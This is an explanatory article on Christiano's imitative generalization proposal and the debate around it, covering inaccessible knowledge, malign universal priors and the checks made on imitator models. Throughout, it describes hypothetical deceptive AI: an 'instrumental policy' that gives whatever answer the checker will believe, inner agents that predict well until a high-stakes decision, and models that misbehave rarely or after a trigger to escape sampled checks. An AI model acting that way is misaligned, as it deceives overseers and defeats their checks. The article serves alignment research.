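# Imitative generalization: Paul Christiano's proposal to make AI learn from data with a human prior

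## Why Christiano called a neural network's prior a safety problem

Imitative generalization is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions whose answers nobody can check. A search selects background knowledge that explains the known data well, people use that knowledge to make predictions, and a model learns to imitate those people. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, published the idea in July 2020 and argued that ordinary training is unsafe without something like it.

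In ordinary training, an engineer fits a model to a set of questions with known answers, D, and then uses it on the questions people want answered, D*. In Christiano's example from *Learning the prior* (2020), D contains forecasts from the last few years, and D* contains questions about the coming years that matter for planning. Nobody can check the model's answers to D* during training, and nobody could check some of them even later.

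Many models fit D equally well and still disagree about D*. Which one the engineer gets depends on the learner's prior, the probability it assigns to each explanation before training on the data. Nobody writes down a neural network's prior; it is implicit in the network's tendency to settle on some fits over others. Christiano lists what that tendency might favor: the fit with the smallest weights, the fit that the usual step-by-step training procedure finds most easily, or the fit that holds up best when parts of the network are randomly switched off. He thinks none of these comes anywhere close to what a person who had learned from D would believe.

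The prior matters little when the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that training cases and later cases are drawn at random from the same pool. A model that does well on a large random sample will then do about as well, on average, on the rest. The prior matters a great deal under distribution shift, when the later cases differ in kind from the training cases. D then doesn't determine the answers on D*, so they depend on the prior.

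Christiano was also thinking about two methods for supervising AI on questions too hard for one person. In amplification, a person splits a question into parts and gives the parts to AI assistants, and a model then learns to imitate the result. Debate trains two models to argue for opposite answers before a human judge, in the hope that the judge can decide questions too hard to answer alone. Both methods let people check more than they could unaided, but by mid-2020 Christiano suspected that neither would be enough.

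Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and then joined OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with what people want. He later moved to the Alignment Research Center. He published the post "Inaccessible information" in June 2020, followed in July by "Better priors as a safety problem", which sets out the danger, and "Learning the prior", which proposes the remedy. In January 2021, Beth Barnes explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* and gave the method its present name.

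### Knowledge that training cannot get at

Suppose a model predicts very well what Alice will say next. Since thoughts cause speech, it may do this using a detailed internal picture of what she is thinking. Anyone can check the predictions, but nobody can check that picture against the facts, and there is no obvious way to train the model to report it. In "Inaccessible information," Christiano calls facts like what Alice is thinking inaccessible.

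Christiano counts a claim as accessible if people can check it directly, perhaps with the help of other accessible facts. A claim is also accessible if the simplest model that answers the checkable questions happens to get it right too. For instance, a model that has learned to predict the next hour or day might also predict the next year, though Christiano finds this kind of transfer "dicey" and does not know whether to count on it. Anything that people cannot reach by these two routes, however often they apply them, is inaccessible. One reader objected that transfer is not much help in any case, because a person who cannot check an answer also cannot tell a correct transfer from a misleading one.

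The examples are mostly ordinary cases in which one fact is accessible but a related one may not be. People can read a financial statement without knowing how much money someone really has, or look at a computer screen without knowing whether an intruder has compromised the machine. They can easily find out whether an argument convinces people, but it can be very hard to find out whether it is correct.

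Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* restates the problem for a world where people have machine learning but have not discovered Newton's laws. Engineers there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts the sky accurately far into the future. They now want it to explain in plain language why the planets move as they do. Because they do not know the true explanation, they cannot reward the network for giving it. They could reward explanations that are short and sound plausible, but many false explanations would also qualify. A commenter under the reply doubted that the network must contain Newton's laws, since ancient astronomers had predictive models of the stars without them. This doubt seems fair, because accurate prediction shows that a model has captured some regularity, which may not be the one people hoped to have explained.

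Suppose a model M answers only checkable questions. People want training on plausibility to produce M*, which uses all of M's machinery and adds a translator that turns M's internal picture into honest answers. The training could instead produce what Christiano calls the instrumental policy, which gives whichever answer it computes will score best with the checker. Asked "Is Alice actually happy?", M* would put its picture of her psychology into words, while the instrumental policy would give the answer the questioner would find most believable.

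The instrumental policy may be simpler to learn than M*. "Which answer will the checker score highest?" is a question with a checkable answer, so M already contains the machinery to answer it. The instrumental policy needs only a short rule that replaces each question with that one, whereas M* needs a whole new translator. The instrumental policy also scores at least as well. When people can check an answer, the true one scores best, so both policies give it. But when people can't check, the truth sometimes looks slightly wrong to them, and M* loses points. If the checks are perfect, the two policies tie, and the learner's prior determines which one the engineer gets.

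This all assumes that M models its own training process quite well, since a weak M would predict poorly what the checker wants. Christiano thinks M will no longer have this handicap by the time it reaches human level. But he also points out that the instrumental policy needs more computation per question, because it has to work out what is true before it works out what to output. A learner that favored less computation over shorter descriptions might therefore tend towards honesty. He doubts that this is enough by itself, because learning works in large part through a preference for simple models, and a system without that preference would not be competitive (about as capable and as cheap as one that skips the safety measure).

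Inaccessible facts are dangerous, on Christiano's account, when people care about them, ignoring them puts a system at a disadvantage, and some AI systems can use them to pursue goals that conflict with human flourishing. He illustrates the disadvantage with a company that runs entirely on experiments with easily measured outcomes. It would use up everything it could not measure, such as the quality of its code, the goodwill of its customers and its standing with regulators. People who could steer AI only by checkable outcomes would be in the same position. People need access to one particular quantity to steer towards human flourishing, whereas an AI with a different aim needs only some long-term goal to be accessible. Christiano therefore did not expect amplification or debate to solve alignment on their own, since both would at some point encounter knowledge that they fail to bring out.

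Flint drew the more radical conclusion that Christiano had made a general case against building AI by search, in which engineers score candidate systems from the outside and keep the best scorer. Airplanes and microwaves are instead designed, by people who understand why they work. Christiano agreed that design's record elsewhere gives grounds for hope, but answered that search was working much better than design in AI, and that he saw his job as preparing for the case where search stays in use. He added that AI systems might one day do the designing. The problem he raised still applies to any system produced by search, including every trained neural network.

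### From a wrong prior to an agent inside the learner

"Better priors as a safety problem" begins with a doubt about the claim in its title. A bad prior makes neural networks need more data and generalize in ways people would not endorse. But if neural networks are the approach that works, aligned and unaligned systems will both use them and both have these problems, so it is unclear why the prior would be a safety problem.

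Christiano answers in the setting of universal priors, which are so broad that they give some weight to every computable way of predicting. The standard example draws a program at random and takes its output as the guess about the data. Shorter programs are likelier draws, and each further bit of length halves a program's weight. In general, a prior P is universal if for every computable prior Q there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every possible sequence of data x,

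P(x) > c Q(x).

The constant may depend on Q but not on x. Taking logarithms makes the meaning plainer:

−log₂ P(x) < −log₂ Q(x) + log₂(1/c).

The quantity −log₂ P(x) measures, in bits, how badly P predicted the whole sequence x. P's total exceeds Q's by less than a fixed number of bits, no matter how long the sequence is. So with enough data, no computable prior does much better than P, and any two universal priors end up making the same predictions.

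The guarantee can be useless when data is finite. Suppose Q takes 10,000 bits to describe, so that c is around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and D consists of 1,000 yes-or-no answers. Coin-flipping gives any such set of answers a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The lower bound the guarantee gives for P is at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is far worse than coin-flipping. A longer D helps, but the inequality limits only the total of P's errors, not when they occur, so they could all occur on D*.

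So it matters how a universal prior arrives at its predictions. Christiano says an explanation can appear directly, as a random program that predicts the data, or indirectly, when the random program is itself another prior, which then predicts the data. He admits that there is no sharp line between the two.

His example is a terrible programming language in which the programmer must type every character ten times. It is still universal, since anyone can write any program in it. Suppose the best explanation of some data is a program of 1,000 characters in a sensible language. Written directly in the terrible language, it takes 10,000. Suppose also that an interpreter for the sensible language, a program that reads and runs programs written in it, takes 200 characters before the repetition and 2,000 after. The interpreter can then read the original 1,000 characters as plain input, for a total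 of 3,000. If characters are chosen at random from a set of 64, the indirect route is 64⁷⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, because it is 7,000 characters shorter. With these numbers, the indirect route is shorter for every program longer than 222 characters, so almost everything complicated goes through the interpreter.

Mark Xu gives a version of this example in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the fullest account of the argument. The Solomonoff prior is the standard universal prior. Xu points out that if the terrible language had a security feature that the sensible one lacked, the feature would protect nobody, because the shortest programs would all run inside the sensible language.

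Christiano next claims that "draw a random program" remains a poor prior even with a decent programming language, and that an intelligent being could improve on it just by thinking. His simplest example is "I think, therefore I am". A being can set aside every hypothesis that fails to explain its existence or on which its choices make no difference. That removes the overwhelming majority of programs and leaves more probability for the real world. The being could also reason about which kinds of description make sense, instead of accepting an arbitrary programming language.

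An agent with a purpose and time to think would therefore have a much better prior than random programs do, and it plays the same role here as the interpreter did in the example. If specifying the agent takes few bits compared with the number its better prior saves on the data, the universal prior will tend to favor programs that produce the data through the agent.

Christiano first made a stranger version of this argument in 2016, in a post called "What does the universal prior actually look like?" Some very short programs simulate whole universes. In some of those universes, life evolves, spreads and realizes that its behavior affects the predictions of somebody elsewhere who is using a universal prior. It can then output good predictions until an important decision depends on them, and bad ones after that. Xu roughly estimates how much information this takes. Conway's Game of Life, a grid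 of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, fits in a handful of bytes, and Xu guesses that between 10 and 1,000 bytes suffice for a universe containing beings with goals. Picking out an important decision made with the universal prior takes perhaps a million bytes, so the bytes needed for the beings are negligible by comparison.

Xu argues that a program which predicts well and then turns bad need not be longer than one which simply predicts well, because the beings work out the strategy for themselves and the program doesn't have to contain it. Xu is less sure whether they would find the effort worth the computing power it takes, and calls that an empirical question.

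Christiano finds the 2016 argument "pretty convincing" but expects most people not to accept it, and many haven't. Michael Cohen wrote a detailed rebuttal, and *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* describes never having been able to make sense of it. In discussion, Christiano accepted a limit on the damage. An agent that spoils a prediction loses weight because the data count against it, so the total harm is bounded unless a single decision can be catastrophic, in which case the agent can simply wait for that decision.

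The July post assumes less than the 2016 story does. It assumes only that the simplest good priors will be goal-directed, in the sense of trying to produce good predictions. Christiano worries that the simplest form of "good prediction" may not carry over to the inaccessible questions that people care about, which would put systems that serve people at a disadvantage against systems whose simple goals never require answering such questions. His reply to the opening doubt is therefore that both kinds of system have the same bad prior, but it hurts the aligned kind more.

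He also worries about treachery. An agent with almost any goal might find it useful to predict well as long as people check its predictions and reward accuracy. The simplest program that predicts well might therefore be an agent with a goal unrelated to prediction, and it would no longer have a reason to be accurate on questions that nobody can check.

### Networks are not random programs

The argument is weakest where Christiano extends it from random programs to deep networks. He thinks the points apply "equally well in practice" because deep networks are also a very broad class of hypotheses, and he says "Inaccessible information" makes the case in a more realistic setting.

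A network of fixed size performs a fixed amount of computation per answer, so it cannot represent every computable Q. Its prior is therefore not universal, and the inequality above does not hold for it. The limit on computation matters even more for the 2016 story. As Xu points out, a universal prior considers only a program's length, not its running time, so it can simulate a universe from its beginning to predict a few keystrokes, which no network can do. The comparison between 10,000 characters and 3,000 also relies on description length, while the candidates Christiano lists for a network's real prior are small weights, ease of finding and robustness to missing parts. These may go along with short descriptions to some degree, but he does not show that they do.

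The appeal to "Inaccessible information" helps only partly. Its argument is about a model that answers informal questions in ordinary language while humans check the answers. This is much closer to real systems, and the argument gives a concrete reason why such a model might contain reasoning about its checkers. But it still depends on which model has the shorter description.

Part of the argument plausibly applies to neural networks even without a universal prior. If a general method of reasoning fits inside a network and predicts D better than a store of particular answers would, then training pushes the network towards that method, and how the network behaves on D* depends on how the method behaves there. But the method could reason its way to good forecasts without having any goals, let alone goals unrelated to prediction. Christiano's argument for treachery requires that training can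 find a method with an unrelated goal as easily as one that simply predicts, and his only support for this is that some goals might be easier to specify than others.

Christiano said it was unclear how serious the two problems are in practice, and he saw only a "reasonable" chance that they would do real harm. But he thought they were huge obstructions in theory, and he preferred to look for a solution that would work whatever future AI turned out to be like, rather than one that relied on facts nobody knew yet.

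Christiano had considered many ways of living with a wrong prior and containing the results, but he came to distrust them because a system with a suboptimal prior is unstable. As long as a better prior exists, training tends to find it, and the engineer struggles to stop it from taking over. His "plan A" became to give the system the right prior at the outset, so that no inner agent could improve on it. A network has limited computing power and can only approximate such a prior, so he asked only that the network be unable to learn a prior that predictably beats the one it started with.

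In support, Christiano said it seems absurd to infer that the world is a rational agent's dream, since the agent has no reason to give the real world more probability than the right prior does. Some readers responded that most minds like ours may well live in simulations. Christiano replied that his point did not depend on how many do, and that he perhaps should have left the subject out.

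## How the method works, step by step

Christiano planned to take the right prior from people. "Learning the prior" begins with a case that needs no machine learning. If D and D* are small and human-quality forecasts are good enough, an engineer can hire someone to read all of D, learn what they can from it, and answer every question in D*.

Now suppose that D is still short enough to read, but D* has too many questions for people to answer them all. The engineer pays people to forecast a random sample of D*, trains a model to predict their forecasts, and uses the model for the rest. The model only ever handles questions from the pool it trained on. The risky step, from D to D*, happens in people's heads, so their prior governs it and the network's does not. (A model that does well on random samples can still fail on rare questions, which is a separate problem.)

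### When D is too large to read

In the case Christiano cares about, D contains billions of examples, and people have time for only a few pages of background. Z is one candidate for those pages. For forecasting, it might contain a few explicit models for extending trends, some important assumptions, and guesses at a wide range of quantities. A person can judge how plausible Z is on its face, which gives Prior(Z). They can also take Z on trust and use it to predict the answer y to a question x, which gives P(y|x, Z). The best candidate, Z*, is the one with the highest value of

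log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y|x, Z),

where the sum runs over every question and answer in D.

This is Bayes' rule in pieces, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) shows. Someone who could take in the whole of D should believe each candidate to the degree

P(Z|D) = Prior(Z) × P(D|Z) / P(D).

P(D) is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest. If the answers in D are independent once Z is fixed, P(D|Z) is the product of the terms P(y|x, Z). Taking logarithms turns that product into the sum above.

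In practice, the independence condition means that Z has to include anything that links the examples. Suppose a recession made hundreds of old forecasts go wrong at once. A person whose Z mentions the recession can predict each outcome separately, but if Z leaves it out, the same person is surprised hundreds of times, and the score drops each time.

Nobody has to think about more than one example at a time. People make small judgments, and a computer adds them up over the whole dataset D.

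Even so, there are far too many judgments. Scoring 1,000 candidates against a million examples takes a billion predictions. Barnes told Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, that with unlimited people and time the search could use human judgments directly. In practice, models have to learn to imitate those judgments. The appendix to Barnes's post gives the procedure, which comes to six steps:

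1. Ask people how plausible various candidates Z are, and train a model to predict their judgments.
2. Ask people how plausible an answer y is to a question x from D, assuming Z, and train a second model to predict that.
3. Search for the Z with the highest total score according to these two models.
4. As the search moves to new kinds of Z, collect fresh judgments about them and retrain both models.
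5. Give the winner, Z*, to people and ask them to judge answers to questions from D*.
6. Train a third model to imitate those judgments, and use it on the rest of D*.

Step 4 is needed because the first two models are reliable only for candidates similar to those people have judged. Christiano points out that the prediction model needs to be accurate only in a small neighborhood of the current Z, so this may be less demanding than it sounds.

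Barnes uses separate prediction models for D and D*, though in practice they would share weights. Christiano's version trains one model on questions from both sets. When a reader asked about the difference, Christiano accepted either arrangement. The only one he ruled out was training a model on D and then running it on D*, which would bring back the distribution shift the method is meant to avoid.

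Barnes thinks it unreasonable to ask people for these probabilities directly. Several pages of detailed claims might have a prior probability of one in 10⁵⁰ or one in 10⁸⁰, and people have no intuition for the difference. They can more easily compare two candidates, or two answers to the same question, and pick the more likely one. The engineer then fits a model that scores each option so that the scores predict people's choices.

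Ratios between priors are enough to rank candidates for Z, because multiplying every prior by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. They are also enough for yes-or-no questions, where the two probabilities must add up to one, so if "yes" is nine times as likely as "no", its probability is 0.9. But the size of the ratio matters as well as its direction, since the search weighs it against the data. People may all find one candidate more plausible than another without having a clear idea whether it is ten times or a thousand times more plausible.

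### Huskies on grass

Barnes illustrates the method with photos of dogs. The people labeling them know what dogs are but can't tell all the breeds apart, and they have no guidebook. D is a set of labeled photos in which every husky happens to stand on snow. D* is a set of unlabeled photos, including some of huskies on grass. Z is a set of written instructions for labeling.

Suppose two candidates differ only in their rule for huskies. One describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. The other is to answer "husky" whenever the bottom half of the picture is mostly white. If D contains 500 huskies and both rules lead people to give each correct label a probability of 0.9, both score 500 × ln 0.9, or about −52.7, on these photos. A network trained on D in the ordinary way could learn either rule, and if it learned the second, it would mislabel the huskies on grass.

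The human prior breaks the tie. If people find the wolf rule a thousand times as plausible as the other rule, its score is higher by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. More examples of huskies on snow don't change this difference, because they affect both scores equally.

Only a photo on which the rules disagree can change the wolf rule's lead. Suppose D also contains a poodle on snow with the label "husky". If the white rule gives that label a probability of 0.9 and the wolf rule gives it 0.05, the photo raises the white rule's score by ln(0.9/0.05), or 2.9, relative to the wolf rule's. Two such photos cut the wolf rule's lead to 1.1, and a third puts the white rule ahead. This result is right if "husky" means a snowy picture in this collection, but wrong if somebody mislabeled three poodles. A husky on grass would instead add 2.9 to the wolf rule's lead.

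So a thousandfold preference carries less weight than three photos that clearly favor the other candidate. When D is large, the human prior affects the result only where the data barely distinguish the candidates. In ordinary training, the network's prior determines the result in those same cases.

With the wolf rule in Z*, the labelers see a husky on grass along with the descriptions of all the breeds, and estimate how likely the dog is to be a husky. The final model learns from their answers. Barnes admits that nobody would label dogs this way, because people could read a breed guide or study D and make their own notes. The method is for cases where no guide exists and the patterns are too complicated for people to find from a few examples. It also assumes that models can imitate people well. With weaker models, the results on D* would reflect the models' limits as well as human judgment.

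The example also shows an ambiguity in Z*, which could be a single best guess or a set of rules weighted by their probabilities. With two contrary photos in D, the wolf rule is only about three times as probable as the white rule (1,000 divided by 18²). If Z* is a single best guess, it contains only the wolf rule, and people give a husky on grass a probability of 0.9. Someone who weighted both rules by their probabilities would give it about 0.69.

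Christiano wants Z to represent the full spread of beliefs. It might contain the statement that the number of people each patient infects is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2 and 3. What he calls Prior(Z) then actually measures how far that spread departs from what people believed beforehand. Barnes likewise told Filan that the search isn't meant to return a point estimate. But *Notes on Learning the Prior* says the concrete descriptions are hard to read as anything other than a search for a single best guess, and notes that Christiano calls Z* the set of assumptions that "works best on the historical data". The difference matters when several candidates score almost equally well and disagree about D*. A single Z can still express uncertainty, but only if someone writes the uncertainty into it and the scoring rewards it correctly.

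### Keeping the lessons in Z

Charlie Steiner, commenting on Christiano's post, asked what separates Z from the prediction model, which Christiano calls f. Since f may have many more parameters than Z, it could store facts about the world and use them to predict better. Z would then contribute little to the predictions, and the knowledge behind them would be in a network that nobody can read.

Christiano replied that this would not improve f's score, because f is trained only to predict what a person would answer given Z. Suppose the search tries a Z that describes huskies as small, hairless dogs. A person using it would say that a wolf-like dog in a photo is probably not a husky. If f has memorized the correct label, "husky", and outputs it anyway, it mispredicts the person's answer and scores worse. A fact about D improves the total score only if it is in Z, where it changes what people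 predict. For this to work, the engineer has to use the known answers in D only to choose Z, never to adjust f directly.

In the reply, Christiano also connected the method to the argument about universal priors by comparing the person to the programming language and Z to the program written in it. If people take the place of the language, the likely explanations are the ones people find natural. The model f is just a fast imitation of the person, who would be far too slow.

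Training a model to predict D and explain its reasoning, with a penalty for explanations that sound suspicious, would be simpler but wouldn't give the same benefit, because nothing ties the explanations to how the model actually makes its predictions. The model could label huskies by the snow and explain that they look like wolves. It would be accurate on D and its explanation would sound sensible, but it would still fail on the photos with grass. In imitative generalization, people use the explanation, Z, to make the predictions. Their only information about huskies comes from Z, so a sensible description that doesn't help them label the photos doesn't improve Z's score on the data.

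### A library that nobody reads in full

A few pages of background would not make people forecast as well as someone who had practiced on D for years, let alone as well as a network trained on D directly. Christiano therefore describes a version in which Z can be a large library of facts and rules of thumb. Amplification or debate takes over the two jobs that people did alone. To predict y, for example, two models debate what to expect about x if everything in Z is true. They quote the short passages that support their case, and the judge needs to understand very little of the rest. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to a person answering each question after a few hours with Wikipedia. The answers would be far better than the person could give unaided, but the reasoning would still be human.

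Debaters could also argue about Prior(Z). *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), by Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger, discusses a protocol that Shah suggested. One debater puts the probability of Z at 10⁻³⁰, with 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other objects that the second half should get 10⁻¹¹, which makes the total 10⁻²⁴. They split the disputed half again and continue until they disagree about a single sentence. For a library of a million sentences, this takes about 20 splits. Irving doubted that people could judge the final step, since the probability of the disputed sentence may depend on all the others.

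Such a library might be many orders of magnitude larger than f if written out in full, so Christiano would have another model, M_Z, produce it on demand. In the simplest design, M_Z receives the number i and returns the ith word of Z. He expected this to be unworkable because it would make the task too hard for M_Z, and preferred to structure Z as a tree. The top of the tree is a complex object. M_Z can explain it in terms of slightly simpler objects, and those in terms of still simpler ones, until a person can read the result. If each object is explained in terms of a thousand simpler ones, three steps lead to a billion objects, but M_Z only has to perform one step at a time.

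The search then has a new difficulty. It has to compare many versions of Z, each of which now exists only as the output of a network, and f can't practically take a whole network as its input. Christiano's solution is a compact code, z. He would train M_Z, through amplification, to imitate the way people with AI assistance come up with hypotheses. Each value of z makes M_Z produce a different library. The search adjusts z to maximize

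log Prior(z) + Σ log f(y|x, z),

and whenever a debate needs a passage from the library, M_Z unpacks it from z. The winning code, z*, is unreadable in itself. People can read only what M_Z produces from it.

The simpler, human-level version can use the same trick, with a model that imitates how unaided people propose new candidates or small changes to the current one. Christiano hopes that this model is easy to learn compared with everything else, and that searching among its codes is strictly easier than the corresponding search over neural networks. He calls both "quite plausible" but offers no experiment to support either, and he describes training M_Z as an open problem.

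A commenter, jon_crescent, worried that the larger version brings back the original danger. The models that help people consult Z are themselves neural networks, and on D* they might encounter parts of Z that they never encountered on D. Christiano answered that the scoring of Z discourages this, because a part that never helps people predict D makes Z more complicated, and so lowers its prior, without improving the predictions. The model that evaluates Prior(Z) therefore has an incentive to look up every such part during training. This works only if that model is good enough to find them all. By the time of this exchange, Christiano had grown less optimistic about M_Z and expected Z to need a structure closer to that of an ordinary trained network.

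### One pass over the data

The method has to offer something beyond debate and amplification, which can already help people answer hard questions. Barnes explained the difference to Filan with an example of two debaters who disagree about how to solve a physics problem. One would use the conservation of energy, and the other would work out the forces. Each prefers an approach because it has tended to work better on the many problems they have tried, not because they have a logical argument for it.

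The standard way to handle such a claim in debate is for the debater to assert that the approach worked in each half of the examples, and for the opponent to challenge whichever half looks false. Barnes considers this impractical, because every such dispute would send the debaters back through the training data. Imitative generalization goes through the data once and stores the lessons in Z. When the debaters disagree about energy and forces, they look up the subject in Z. A debate can then end either in a step of reasoning that the judge can check or in something that people have already learned from the data with the help of Z.

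The search has to score many candidates against D before it settles on one, so "once" slightly understates the work. But the computation needed for the search doesn't grow with the number of later disputes. Someone relying on debate alone would have to run a new pass over D for each dispute, refuse to answer questions of this kind, or accept the model's claims about the data without checking them. The last option is the unsafe one, so saving computation also affects which answers people can trust.

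In the same exchange, jon_crescent asked why an amplified person couldn't consult D directly, without going through Z. Christiano replied that the person would still have to decide what to do with D, and that their method would need to be at least as useful as what machine learning does with the same data. The objective is one proposal for what to do with D. Going through Z also takes less work if Z is much smaller than D, as jon_crescent acknowledged.

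Irving at first suspected that the best version of the method might be debate with cross-examination, in which a debater can question separate copies of the opponent to expose contradictions. He changed his mind while writing. His example is economist Tyler Cowen's argument that government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to price, while a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. A model could defend the stimulus in one debate and the minimum wage in another without contradicting itself in either. As Irving and colleagues understand the method, if people could score Z as a whole, removing the conflict would improve its score. Hubinger proposed letting debaters cite what their opponent would have said in answer to a different question, so that debate could catch some of these cases by itself. This would help with consistency, but the debaters still wouldn't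 learn from it which approach to physics problems had worked better in the data.

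## Does imitating people on the new questions remove the danger?

Christiano's safety claim is that people, rather than a neural network, generalize from the training data D to the new questions D*. An early commenter on "Learning the prior" asked whether the same problem remains, since the model trained to imitate people's answers also has a strange prior. Christiano replied that engineers can draw as many i.i.d. samples from D* as they like, and that neural networks are fine under those conditions.

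### Failures too rare to show up in a sample

Daniel Kokotajlo was not convinced. Suppose a model trains on N human answers and then handles 10N more questions from the same pool. It can't distinguish training from use, but it could give a disastrous answer at random with probability 1/(10N) each time. It would then have about a 90% chance of giving no disastrous answers in training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Hubinger agreed. He wrote that sampling from the real pool guarantees the right behavior with unlimited data, but that with finite data, training can still find a deceptive model that misbehaves some of the time.

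Christiano conceded that i.i.d. training bounds only the average quality of the answers. The bound is also loose. A model that fails on 0.3% of questions has about a 5% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of passing all of 1,000 random checks. Passing them all therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows some 3,000 failures in a million answers. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million checks without a failure, each requiring a person to work out an answer from Z*. For dog photos, 3,000 mistakes hardly matter, but a low average failure rate is little reassurance if a single wrong answer could be ruinous.

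Today's models have rare failures of this kind. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to several models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, complied with 1.6% of them when it gave its most likely answer. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. A tester who asked each question once would have missed most of the risk, though nothing suggests that the model's failures were deliberately timed.

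Such failures may be predictable from a smaller sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each test question was to produce a bad answer, and extrapolated from the highest estimates. When 900 questions were used to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. This method helps when the probability of failure varies smoothly from question to question, but it would help much less with a model that behaves perfectly until one particular cue appears.

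Christiano did not intend the method to solve this part of the problem. The usual remedy is some form of adversarial training, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail and then train it on them. This only works if someone can recognize a failure, and without Z* nobody can tell a good answer on D* from a bad one. As he put it, "before you weren't even in the game". He granted that the real questions will drift after training, so the i.i.d. condition never holds exactly. His aim was to turn the problem of answers nobody could judge into an ordinary robustness problem, which is a real gain even if the robustness problem turns out to be hard.

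### What the checks are worth

In a reply post, "Learning the prior and generalization", Hubinger argued that networks' priors matter even with i.i.d. data. No test can establish that a training set and a new example came from the same source, because for any new example, some source would have produced the training set and given the example any probability one chooses. A network that does well on new samples must therefore have a prior that favors the actual source over the many others that fit the training set. A commenter on Christiano's post made a similar point, that two networks of different designs trained on the same human answers would almost surely disagree on some inputs, and only their designs could explain the difference.

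He also doubted that the data could be truly i.i.d., because people use some answers and only train on others, and a deceptive model might treat the two differently. He valued Christiano's scheme for its verifiability. For any question in D*, an engineer can ask a person with Z* and compare the answers. In amplification without Z*, the standard for a correct answer either takes too much computation or refers back to the model itself. If the engineer checks at random times, the checks give a fair picture of the model's average behavior, but they guarantee nothing about the worst case.

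Rohin Shah thought this was ordinary validation, testing a model on examples held back from training. If a network's prior were hopeless, he said, the model would fail validation and nobody would deploy it. Hubinger replied that he was worried about a dangerous prior rather than a hopeless one, since a dangerous prior could produce a model that does well on validation for the wrong reasons.

Shah and Hubinger argued over a model that has to forecast new COVID cases for the next 14 days, with a Z* that contains a formula for exponential growth. Shah imagined that the model follows the formula until somebody factors RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose factors nobody has found, and then gives wildly wrong forecasts. No check made in advance would reveal this, because the factors would not have appeared yet, so he asked how verifiability helps. Hubinger answered that a deceptive model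 has much more freedom if people trust its forecasts than if they keep checking some at random. This seems right for a model that fails often once the factors appear, since continued checks would soon catch it, but they would probably miss a model that fails only once.

Shah described Hubinger's proposal as randomly splitting the later questions into some to check and some to trust, which is a way of making i.i.d. samples. Hubinger concluded that the training data need not match the later questions at all, as long as the checked questions do. Shah replied that matching training data makes the model do well on the checks. They eventually agreed that similarity between training and validation data helps the model's capability, while similarity between validation and deployment data helps safety. An engineer who follows this advice would keep paying people to answer new questions with Z* for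 as long as the model is in use.

Hubinger wanted to go further and let the model justify its answer, so that the checker would only have to be convinced that a person with Z* would have said the same. Shah objected that this assumes people are convinced only of true things. Hubinger acknowledged the concern but pointed out that debate already relies on very similar assumptions.

### Building a safe prior with an unsafe learner

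Another reader objected that the plan is circular. If the prior of an ordinary network may be dangerous, the networks that help find Z* may be dangerous too. If an agent inside such a network could corrupt the network's predictions, it would also have every reason to corrupt the prior it is helping to learn. The reader could think of only two solutions, a learner too weak to corrupt the prior or tools for inspecting networks that are good enough to verify the result. The agent would also have an incentive to make its work look safe to those tools.

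The fresh human judgments that engineers collect during the search offer some protection, since they can catch a helper that misreports how plausible people find Z. But as before, people check only a sample of cases, and this protects less well during a search because a search for the highest score tends to find cases where the helpers overrate a candidate. Those may be the cases nobody has checked yet.

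A milder version of this weakness already exists in image recognition. Adversarial examples are pictures altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them, while people see nothing wrong. A commenter asked Christiano whether a classifier trained by his method would still be vulnerable if D and D* were random halves of the same image collection. He said yes, because the final model only approximates people's judgments, as existing image classifiers do.

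Shah summarized both of Christiano's July posts in his Alignment Newsletter. He saw benefits in the scheme, but noted that training that rewards human-like generalization does not guarantee it. A model might seek power and give the answers people would give only because doing so helps it gain power. Researchers would still need a way to prevent misaligned inner goals, which are goals a model picks up in training that differ from what its makers intended. Shah thought that solving this problem might also deal with unsafe priors. Imitative generalization might then be unnecessary, which would be welcome because it could be much harder than ordinary training.

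### The case that imitators are safe

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter think the fear of a treacherous imitator is mostly mistaken. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), they observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let it die out if they did. A model that took control and let humanity die out would be a terrible imitation of a person, and easy to tell from one. Advanced imitators will probably imitate well, so anyone who expects this outcome needs a very careful argument. They consider six such arguments and reject them all.

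One of the six is Christiano's argument from 2016, in which beings inside a simulated universe predict the data well until an important decision depends on them. Cohen and Hutter compare it with a plainer explanation. The beings have to choose which world to imitate from some range of important and exploitable worlds, and then choose the place in that world where the data come from. A program could draw from the same range directly, without any beings. Write L for the bits needed to pick out our world and the right place in it, W for the bits needed to define the range, and B for the bits needed to describe the beings and get them to attempt the scheme. The two explanations then cost

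beings: B + L,  direct: W + L.

L appears in both, so the difficulty of locating the data gives the beings no advantage. The comparison depends on whether W is smaller than B, and Cohen and Hutter are confident that it is. They argue that the scheme is impractical and its payoff very abstract, so intelligence alone would not lead beings to try it, and B must also account for an extra motive. They add that if the beings were the simpler explanation, we should believe that such beings also explain our own experience.

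The other side can answer that a few simple rules may produce beings who work out for themselves which worlds are important, whereas the direct program has to contain a definition of importance. Xu's rough estimate for such a universe would make B very small. Nobody has a comparable estimate for W, so comparing the two relies on intuition about what can be described briefly.

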